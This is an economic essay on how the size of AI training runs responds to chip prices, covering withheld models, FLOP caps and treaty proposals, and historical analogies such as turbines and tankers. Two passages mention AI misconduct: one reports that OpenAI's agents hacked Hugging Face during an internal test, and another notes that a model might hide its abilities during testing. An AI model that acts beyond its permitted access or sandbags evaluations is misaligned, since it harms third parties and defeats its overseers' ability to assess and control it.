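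In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. People at both companies are debating whether to use future frontier models only internally, and some think training should stop entirely.

Like any other fall in a run's value, the risk of having to withhold the model makes the run smaller but doesn't by itself weaken the response of run size to the price of computation. If a lab thought there was a 30 percent chance that it couldn't sell its next model, and the model had no other use, the Chinchilla elasticity of 0.87 implies that the lab would make the run 27 percent smaller. The response does weaken if larger models are harder to control, because the chance of release then falls as the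 run grows, and cheaper chips don't raise that chance.

A withheld model can still be valuable inside the lab. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which appears to be stronger than its best public model at the time, but that employees use it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. At $2 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs $2 billion. If a model from that run made $10 billion of research a fifth more productive, the gain would cover the cost of the run even if the lab had no customers for the model.

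The lab can also use the model to train smaller ones to sell, or build products around it without giving customers direct access. Competitors can't distil a model they can't query, so withholding access may lengthen the lab's lead. However, a lab that sells less has less revenue to pay for its next run, and investors may not accept research gains in place of revenue for long.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't remove the danger either. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, and Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work. If a lab considers the training itself too dangerous, the size of its runs no longer depends on the price of chips. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on how well labs can monitor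 their models, and says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

Whether one lab's pause would limit the industry's largest run depends on the other labs. When OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August over its hacking abilities, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its planned safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI released Astra within weeks, initially limiting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. In the contest with four labs, if one stopped training, each of the other three would spend 19 percent more.

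## Legal caps on the size of a training run

A law could forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP. If chips then became cheaper, a lab at the limit would pay less for its run but could not legally make it larger. No country appears to have such a law in force as of December 2026. Several laws mention FLOP, but only to decide which developers have extra duties.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

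Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but it may train a model of any size. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above this threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. A bill in the US Congress uses the same figure, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

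Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain that FLOP suits this purpose because developers can calculate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But FLOP is only loosely linked to danger, so they recommend thresholds only as a first filter. Regulators would then examine the models above the threshold more closely before deciding what their developers must do. A simple cap has no such second stage, so it forbids large runs even when the model would be harmless and does nothing about dangerous models trained below the limit.

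### Proposals to forbid larger runs

In 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* set out a draft ban modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) gave a more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt development of AI far more capable than humans.

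The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a thousandth of GPT-6 Astra's reported training compute and a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model. To enforce the ban, countries would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and allow groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents only at monitored sites. A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other members could eventually act to disrupt its AI projects.

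The physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow much larger runs. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023; current version 2025) proposes a hard limit on the computation used in training, for example 10²⁷ FLOP, and a second limit on how fast an AI system may compute when people use it, for example 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The table shows what a run at each limit costs on H100s at $2 an hour and 35 percent utilisation, and what it would cost after five years if computation per dollar kept rising by 49 percent a year.

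| Limit | What happens above it | Cost now | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | $1.6 million | $220,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties (EU) | $16 million | $2.2 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Duties (California, New York) | $160 million | $22 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban (Aguirre) | $1.6 billion | $220 million |

Several prominent proposals of 2026 limit something other than FLOP. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence, which the bill defines by what a system can do. Two proposals from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, would limit the share of a lab's computation that goes into making models more capable (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026; Larsen and Dean, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026).

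### What labs would do with the money

A cap changes only the runs that would otherwise exceed it. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but GPT-6 Astra would have exceeded it by a factor of about ten. As chips got cheaper, smaller developers' runs would keep growing until they also reached the cap.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about 0.3 percent of OpenAI's $50 billion compute commitment for 2026. The whole sum would buy about 300 such runs now and about 2,300 after five years of cheaper chips. A lab barred from larger runs could easily spend the money on testing every promising idea at full size instead of only on small models, which might speed up algorithmic progress.

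Labs would also have a stronger incentive to let models reason for longer instead of doing larger training runs. Aguirre's second limit, 10²⁰ FLOP/s, is meant to contain this, but it is high enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to write 500 million tokens per second. That is as much as five million copies could write at 100 tokens per second each.

As chips get cheaper, labs gain more from illegally exceeding the cap. If a lab has the Chinchilla elasticity of 0.87 and would like a run ten times the size of the cap, one more FLOP at the cap is worth about 14 times its market price to the lab. After five years of progress in chips, it would be worth about 100 times its market price.

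A cap could also stop limiting the size of a lab's runs. With an elasticity of 0.5, cheaper chips and better algorithms together shrink the run a lab wants by about 30 percent a year. If its budget and the demand for its models didn't change, a lab that started out wanting ten times the cap would want less than the cap within seven years, and the price of chips would then affect the size of its run again. With an elasticity of 0.87, the run the lab wants grows by 23 percent a year instead, so the cap holds it back more each year.

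### What a fixed cap allows over time

As algorithms improve, a fixed number of FLOP produces a better model each year. The next table applies this to a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming that algorithms keep making each FLOP three times as useful every year.

| Years after the cap begins | Cost of a run at the cap | FLOP it would have taken at the start to do as well | Cost of matching the first capped model |
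|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160 million | 10²⁶ | $160 million |
| 1 | $108 million | 3 × 10²⁶ | $36 million |
| 3 | $49 million | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | $1.8 million |
| 5 | $22 million | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | $90,000 |

After five years, a legal run would perform as well as a run 243 times as large would have at the start, or one 24 times the reported size of GPT-6 Astra. The figure of 243 would fall to 32 if algorithmic progress were a factor of 2 a year, and rise to nearly 7,800 at a factor of 6. A cap might slow that progress, since Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, but labs would also have far more money for research, which might speed it up.

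A cap would also shrink the lead of the richest labs. Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors in computation tend to discover new capabilities first. This gives governments some time to prepare before cheaper computation lets others copy those capabilities. Under a cap, extra money no longer buys a larger run, so a lab can stay ahead only through better methods, better data or more computation per answer. If someone published a method after five years that made models at the cap dangerous, anyone with $22 million could use it at once, and governments would have had no earlier warning from a larger model. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, expected rising training costs to leave the frontier to a handful of companies, but a fixed cap would open it to more of them.

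### Lowering the cap

Governments would have to divide the cap by three every year to keep the permitted capability constant. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 4 × 10²³ after five years. A run at the original cap occupies about 37,000 H100s for three months, while a run at the lowered cap would occupy only 150 for the same period. Inspectors would have to watch a few large companies at first, and eventually universities and small businesses.

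Thresholds that trigger legal duties, by contrast, would have to rise over time if regulators want to concentrate on the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from about 30 at the start of 2027 to over 200 by 2030, with a plausible range of 61 to 528. Legislatures may be slow to raise or lower a threshold. Under the congressional bill that Biometric Update describes, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

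Heim and Koessler discuss an alternative measure, *effective compute*, which multiplies FLOP by the efficiency of the algorithms. A cap on effective compute would automatically allow fewer FLOP as algorithms improved. But applying it would require measuring algorithmic efficiency, which for methods like the transformer varies with the size of the run.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. A cap that fell by a fixed factor every year would be far too high after such a discovery. The limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites would also become too high as algorithms improved. Dividing it by three every year to compensate would bring it below a single H100 within three years, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone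 could or should monitor ordinary people's computers.

Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research on better general-purpose algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The plan has become harder to carry out since they wrote it in 2025, because AI agents now do some of those researchers' work. They had warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which would be more intrusive.

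### What counts towards the cap

A cap needs a rule for deciding which FLOP belong to a run. This rule is fairly simple to write for pre-training but much harder to write for RL. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each problem and the lab trains it only on the best one. If the attempts are equally long, a law that counted only training and not generation would miss 97 percent of the computation. A law that also counted generation would need a rule for answers that a lab produced for customers and later used as training data. Larsen and Dean give these answers their own category in their system for reporting computation.

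Labs could also divide a large run into smaller ones that are each legal. *Keep the Future Human* has rules against the most obvious ways to do this. The computation counted for a fine-tuned model includes the original training, the fine-tuning and any computation used to prepare the fine-tuning data. The computation counted for a distilled model includes the training of the larger model it learned from. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a lab could not distill a model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP into one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, although each run is legal by itself.

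Models now learn from text written by earlier models, which learned from still earlier ones. If a legal cap counted the computation used across the whole chain, the total would rise with each generation until labs could no longer train on their own models' outputs without exceeding the cap.

The rules are lenient in other cases. If a lab trains several models and people choose which one to keep, the compute used to train the discarded ones doesn't count toward the cap. A rich lab could therefore train fifty models at the cap and keep the best. It could also combine ten models, each trained at the cap, into an ensemble. A law could count the total compute used to train all ten, but it would then have to define when models that work together become a single system, and AI agents already routinely call other models.

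### Limits on chips and on shares of computation

Because labs can easily hide FLOP in their records, some proposals also limit the machines. A cluster of 16 H100s at 35 percent utilisation needs three weeks to perform 10²² FLOP and nearly six years to perform 10²⁴, so one unmonitored cluster would take too long to break Scher and colleagues' ban. But 23 such clusters connected over the internet could break it in three months at the same utilisation, though slow connections would probably reduce utilisation. The chips would have cost about $12 million in 2025. If computing power per dollar improved by 49 percent a year, the same computing power would cost about $1.6 million five years later.

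Limiting new buildings would do less to restrict training runs. Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the Senate in March, would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI, but it would not cap the size of training runs. Colossus 2 alone has room for a run far larger than GPT-6 Astra's, and owners could put better chips into existing buildings. The industry's trade group objected that the moratorium would slow internet services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

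Larsen and Dean propose instead that a lab use at most 15 percent of its computation to make its models more capable, including experiments, data generation and training. In their example of a lab today, the share is 64 percent. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Going from 64 to 15 percent divides the computation for this work by 4.3, and a lab whose total computation quadruples every year would make up for that in just over a year.

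A limit on the share of compute spent on capabilities therefore lowers the size of runs once, but runs can still grow as compute gets cheaper. If chips deliver twice as many FLOP per dollar, 15 percent of the same budget buys twice as many FLOP. The limit also might not reduce the largest run. A lab with a compute budget of $50 billion could still spend $7.5 billion on capabilities, which would pay for a run more than four times the reported size of GPT-6 Astra if the lab gave up its other experiments.

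Lifland and colleagues suggest stricter numbers, at least 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research. If both are percentages of the lab's total computation, at most 5 percent would be left for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, auditors would check only that the lab published the code and results, with few exceptions. A lab would then have little to gain from disguising capabilities work as safety research, because its competitors could read it.

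### Testing capabilities instead

A law could also limit what models can do, which is what lawmakers who worry about superintelligence care about. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office that contains no FLOP figure. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans in advance, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

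A limit on capability doesn't need adjusting when algorithms improve. Like an agreed limit on how fast models improve, it would stop cheaper chips from enlarging the runs of labs that had reached it. But a lab can test a model only after training at least part of it. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that once a dangerous model exists, controlling it means controlling inference too. A model might also hide its abilities during a test. A FLOP cap avoids these problems because it applies before training starts. Governments could therefore use one as an outer limit and test the models trained below it.

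Lifland and colleagues propose a variant that restricts the use of models rather than their training. A lab would have to wait, for example, nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. This would make a large run less valuable to a lab that wanted the model mainly for its own research. Runs would therefore be smaller, but they would still grow as computation became cheaper.

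### Checking compliance at home and abroad

Outsiders' estimates of a training run's FLOP are too rough to enforce a cap, so inspectors would need access to the labs' own records. Larsen and Dean want each lab to log every job on its chips, including the user, chip type and duration, and an independent auditor to check the totals. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that independent auditors could verify limits on frontier development. But auditing a company that has to open its records is much easier than finding a secret data centre in another country.

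Scher and colleagues think international verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers. But inspectors can't check a chip if they don't know where it is, and millions are already in use. They argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the chips, which could expose company secrets.

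A national cap would limit the industry's largest run only until developers elsewhere exceeded the cap. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

China and the United States also want different things from a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A uniform cap would meet this objection because China could catch up. The United States would then lose its lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. When Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September, President Trump replied that the country had to stay ahead of China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown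 push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged major safety legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident.

A cap would also deprive the public of any benefits the forbidden models could have brought. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models and would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would make it illegal to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would preserve far more of the benefits, but he concedes in *Keep the Future Human* that it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems.

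## Technologies whose largest units stopped growing as costs fell

The largest steam turbines, oil tankers and airliners stopped getting bigger after decades of growth, although no law limited their size. Engineers kept improving these technologies, and people kept using more of them. Growth in size usually stopped because of an engineering problem, a fall in demand or a cheaper way to get the same result, and training runs could face all three.

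### Power-station turbines

General Electric delivered the first 5-megawatt steam turbine to a Chicago utility in 1903. Coal-fired units (a boiler with its turbine and generator) reached 300 megawatts in the 1930s and 1,300 megawatts by the 1970s, according to Power Magazine's *History of Power*.

Utilities wanted large generating units because they cost less per megawatt. Gordon (1992), in *Forward into the Past*, cites an engineers' rule of thumb that one percent more capacity adds only 0.6 percent to the cost. By that rule, doubling a unit's capacity cuts the cost per megawatt by about 24 percent. Westinghouse estimated in *Westinghouse Engineer* (1966) that larger equipment had lowered utilities' costs of buying and running it by 25 to 35 percent in 15 years.

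Before the Second World War, manufacturers of steam generating units fixed the problems of each new design before moving on to the next. When demand surged after the war, they began planning larger units before they had any experience running the previous ones. By the end of the 1960s, utilities had found that units above 600 megawatts could be out of service five times as much as units of around 100 megawatts. A seven-pound turbine blade had to withstand up to 33 tons of centrifugal force, and raising the steam temperature by 100 degrees had made corrosion fifty times worse.

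According to figures Gordon quotes for 1969 to 1980, 100-megawatt units were available 83 percent of the time and 900-megawatt units 63 percent. That drop cancels the saving from one doubling in size. Going from 100 to 900 megawatts takes more than three doublings, so the large unit could still be cheaper to build per available megawatt. But the utility also had to pay for repairs and extra maintenance staff. Modern Power Systems adds that near the largest attainable size, the cost per megawatt hardly falls and can even rise.

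Weak demand is a rival explanation for why generating units stopped growing. *Fifteen years later* (Hirsh, 2013) reports that after the 1973 energy crisis, higher fuel costs raised electricity prices, and growth in US consumption slowed to about 2 percent a year. For the earlier limits on size, Gordon favours the engineering explanation, because new plants in the late 1940s had two units on average, and utilities would have bought a single larger unit if manufacturers had offered one at a lower cost per megawatt.

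Later history also points to engineering as the reason units stopped growing. Even with growth of 2 percent a year, US electricity consumption more than doubled between 1973 and 2012. China, where demand grew much faster, opened a 1,350-megawatt coal unit in 2022, only 4 percent larger than the largest units of the 1970s. It converts 49.4 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, according to Power Magazine's *China’s Pingshan Phase II Sets New Bar*, while US plants had stayed at about 33 percent since the late 1950s (the two figures may use slightly different definitions). The same engineers' next design is smaller, at 660 megawatts, and has an efficiency above 50 percent. Seetao's *The world's first 630 ℃ secondary reheating unit* (2026) credits a 1,000-megawatt unit with a new efficiency record.

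Turbines are an imperfect example of size failing to respond to cost, because costs also stopped falling for a while. The real price of electricity rose by 1.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1988. Gas turbines later gave utilities another efficient way to generate power. By 2018, a plant that combined gas and steam turbines had reached 63 percent efficiency, yet in 2022 the most powerful plant to use a gas turbine alone produced only 411 megawatts.

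The turbine makers' problem resembles the one OpenAI had after GPT-4.5, when it lacked the time and computation to test its new methods on a larger model. OpenAI solved it within about a year and a half. A lab can drop a disappointing model and start again, but a utility has to keep a faulty turbine for decades.

### Oil tankers

A standard American tanker of 1942 could carry about 16,000 tonnes. The largest tankers passed 100,000 tonnes in 1959 and 200,000 in 1966, and peaked at 565,000 in 1980 with the Seawise Giant, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Comparison between a Contemporary and a Second World War Tanker* and The Shipyard Blog's *Knock Nevis*. Nobody has built a larger one since. The largest tankers in service in 2015, of a class introduced in 2002, carried 442,000 tonnes, 22 percent less than the Seawise Giant, according to the International Transport Forum's *The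 Impact of Mega-Ships*.

The oil industry magazine Aramco World (1966) wrote that "no one really knows" where the growth of tankers would stop. It warned that a tanker makes money only if it is always working and always full, and that many ports couldn't take such large cargoes. Then the oil crises of the 1970s cut demand. Of the five largest tankers ever built, three were scrapped within ten years, according to Marine Insight's *5 Biggest Oil Tankers Which Are Now Scrapped*.

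Oil demand has grown to almost double its 1973 level (Argus Media, 2024), so weak demand can't explain why the Seawise Giant's size record still stands. Shipowners have ordered new supertankers, which carry over 3 million barrels each, but none as large.

One reason oil tankers stopped growing is the depth of the sea. The Seawise Giant had a draught of 24.6 metres when fully loaded, but the Malacca Strait, on the main route from the Persian Gulf to East Asia, limits ships to about 20 metres, according to Malchow (2017), in *Growth in containership sizes to be stopped?*. Making ships cheaper doesn't remove this limit, just as making chips cheaper doesn't increase the amount of text that people have written. Shipowners in the 1970s also had less demand than they had expected, as would a lab that reserved computation for customers who never came.

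### Nuclear weapons and airliners

The yield of the largest nuclear weapons grew rapidly until 1961 and has not grown since. The two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 had yields of 0.015 and 0.021 megatons. By 1960, the United States had deployed a bomb of 25 megatons, according to NTI's *Megatonnage of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*. In 1961, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, still the largest ever tested. The total yield of the US arsenal declined steadily from the mid-1960s, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997). The largest US weapon listed in Brookings' *50 Facts About U.S. Nuclear Weapons Today* has a yield of 1.2 megatons.

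Military planners found that better accuracy could replace a larger yield. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows only with the cube root of the yield:

yield needed ∝ (distance from the target)³

A weapon that lands half as far from a missile silo needs only an eighth of the yield to destroy it. A 1.2-megaton weapon can therefore be as effective against the silo as a 25-megaton one if it lands 2.8 times closer.

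Several small weapons also destroy a larger area than one big weapon of the same total yield. The area grows with the yield to the power 2/3, so ten 1-megaton weapons destroy about twice the area of a single 10-megaton weapon. Countries built as many as 60,000 nuclear weapons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?*, even as the largest ones went out of use.

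Greater accuracy made smaller nuclear weapons more effective, much as reasoning training let GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller training run. Accuracy also made limits on size easier to accept. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 0.15 megatons, the total yield of the US arsenal had already been falling for about a decade. A cap on the size of training runs would probably also meet less resistance if labs had already found a better use for their computation.

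Airliners stopped growing because smaller ones became good enough. The Airbus A380, which entered service in 2007, is the largest passenger aircraft ever built and is allowed to carry up to 853 people. Airbus delivered the last of 251 in 2021. Airlines preferred newer twin-engine aircraft, which were easier to fill and just as economical per seat. AI labs make a similar choice when they train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to serve, but the extra training can make the run larger.

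### Container ships

Container ships kept growing for many more years than tankers did. Their average capacity took almost 30 years to reach 1,500 TEU (twenty-foot containers), then only a decade to double. From 1996 to 2015, the weight that the average container ship could carry grew by 90 percent, compared with 21 percent for the average tanker. The largest container ships carried about 18,000 TEU in 2013, and by 2015 shipping lines had ordered ships that could carry over 21,000.

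Container ships kept growing even though each increase in size saved less money. The International Transport Forum estimates that the move to ships of about 19,000 TEU saved only a sixth to a quarter as much per container as the previous increase. At least 55 percent of the apparent saving came from engines designed for lower speeds, which a smaller ship could also have used. Malchow calculates that going from 4,000 to 8,000 TEU reduces the ship's weight per container by 15 percent, but going from 14,000 to 18,000 TEU reduces it by only 5 percent.

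A larger ship also has to sail nearly full to cost less per container. Malchow cites an estimate that a 21,000-TEU ship costs 11 percent less per container than a 14,000-TEU ship if both are full. The larger ship costs more per container if it sails more than 11 percent empty while the smaller one is full.

Ships kept growing because shipping lines compete mainly on price, so when one ordered larger ships, the others followed to avoid falling behind. Together they ordered more capacity than trade required, which lowered prices and left ships partly empty. Malchow describes a process in which every company acts rationally but all end up worse off. Competition between AI labs has the same structure and could also keep training runs growing after larger models no longer earn back their cost.

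But the shipping lines had help from ports, which competed for their business by dredging channels and buying larger cranes, often with public money. The International Transport Forum estimates that accommodating the largest ships costs roughly an extra $400 million a year. Labs don't have this help, so they or their suppliers have to pay for most of what a larger training run needs.

Container ships may be nearing a size limit. Malchow calculated in 2017 that, if the trend until then continued, ships would reach 23,000 TEU around 2020 and 30,000 from 2025. In November 2026, Maersk ordered twelve ships of 24,000 TEU for delivery in 2030 and 2031, according to Ship & Bunker's *Maersk Orders 12 LNG Dual-Fuel Boxships of 24,000 TEU, Its Largest Yet* (2026). They will be the largest in its fleet, but other lines already have ships of that size. Competition between shipping lines seems to have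 delayed the end of growth by decades, but not prevented it.

### Markets that became less responsive to price

Demand can also become less elastic as a market matures. Suppose that buyers would use some maximum amount of a product if it were free, and that m is the fraction of this amount they use at the current price p:

m = 1 ÷ (1 + (p/p₀)^k)

Here p₀ is the price at which they use half the maximum, and k determines how quickly use rises as the price falls. The price elasticity then works out as

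elasticity = k × (1 − m)

The elasticity is therefore proportional to the demand that remains unmet. The table shows what happens if k is 2.

| Share of demand already met | Elasticity | Effect of halving the price on spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | rises by 54% |
| 50% | 1 | falls by 20% |
| 90% | 0.2 | falls by 46% |

The same product can thus show backfire when it is new and a weak break once most people have as much of it as they want. Cotton cloth, steel and artificial light roughly followed this pattern. At first, lower prices brought in so many new buyers and uses that spending rose. Later, people who already had enough clothes and well-lit rooms mostly spent less instead of buying more.

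Production of British coal, the original case of the Jevons paradox, peaked in 1913 at about 280 million tonnes a year and eventually fell to levels last seen in the 1700s, according to APNIC's *The Jevons Paradox and Internet centrality* (2025). Epoch AI notes in its essay on algorithmic progress that most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency reduces total energy use.

Computing is the closest precedent for AI. Its price fell by a factor of about 1.57 a year between 1945 and 2006, close to the recent rate for AI chips, yet spending on it shrank as a share of US GDP after the dot-com crash of 2000. Spending in dollars still grew modestly and bought far more computation. Epoch AI suggests that products such as smartphones kept opening new markets, but not fast enough or large enough to raise computing's share of GDP again.

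Even if spending on AI levelled off in the same way, the largest training runs might keep growing. Training runs grew rapidly in years when computing as a whole had a smaller share of the economy than in 2000. One use can grow quickly within a mature market if it starts small enough.

### The fibre glut

The telecommunications crash after 2000 showed that a growing market can still ruin the firms that supply it. According to *Jevons or DWDM?* (divergentcompute, 2026), a newsletter article about AI spending, half a trillion dollars of debt financed the fibre-optic cables laid from 1996 to 2001. In the same years, engineers learned to send many colours of light through a single strand of fibre, which multiplied its capacity by 10 to 100. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash, but revenue per strand collapsed and shareholders lost more than $2 trillion. The article gives no sources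 for these figures.

Sending more light through the same strand of optical fiber is like using a better algorithm, because both get more out of equipment the owner already has, and the same formula applies. If a strand carries ten times as much traffic at the same cost, and demand for traffic has a price elasticity of 0.5, traffic roughly triples but companies need 68 percent fewer strands.

The article's proposed test, whether AI revenue grows faster than computation per dollar, is too strict. If a company's spending stays the same, the same revenue is enough to pay its bills, however much its chips improve. The fibre companies failed because they had borrowed against revenue that never arrived, so it is better to compare a lab's revenue with the computation it has promised to buy.

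### Faster growth and a larger market

Training runs have grown far faster than any of these technologies did.

| | Growth of the largest unit | Growth per year | Time for training runs to grow as much, at 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired units | 5 megawatts (1903) to 1,300 (1970s) | 8% | 3.5 years |
| Oil tankers | 16,000 tonnes (1942) to 565,000 (1980) | 10% | 2.2 years |
| US nuclear weapons | 0.021 megatons (1945) to 25 (1960) | 60% | 4.4 years |

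Turbines took about 20 years to grow fivefold, and even that left manufacturers too little time to learn from each design. AI labs have had one year for the same growth in training runs. They can correct mistakes faster than turbine manufacturers could, but within a few years they could also reach a limit that now looks far away.

The main objection to all these precedents is that AI might replace human labour, a far larger market than any earlier computing product had. The demand formula above gives an elasticity of 1 if today's sales meet half of all the demand there will ever be for chatbots, and 1.99 if they meet only half a percent of the demand for all the work that AI could eventually do. Today's sales figures fit both cases, because the difference depends on what future models will be able to do. If AI can replace most workers, the history of computing after 2000 is a poor guide to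 how much people will spend on AI.

But a huge market doesn't necessarily lead to larger units. Electricity also replaced a great deal of human labour as factories installed electric motors, and its use kept growing long after turbines reached their maximum size. Utilities met the demand by building more turbines. Similarly, an airline with more passengers can buy more aircraft rather than larger ones.

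Unlike these technologies, AI models can be copied at almost no cost. A utility that needs ten times as much power must buy ten times as much capacity, in large units or small ones. A lab can train a model once and serve any number of customers with it, so a better model is worth more with each new customer. Under the earlier rule for dividing computation between training and answering, the best size for a training run grows with the square root of the number of answers. A market 100 times larger would therefore justify a run 10 times larger, which is less than a year and a half of growth at the recent pace. Replacing workers would also require better answers than today's models give. That would justify an even larger run, unless labs found a cheaper way to improve the answers, as weapon designers did when they improved accuracy.
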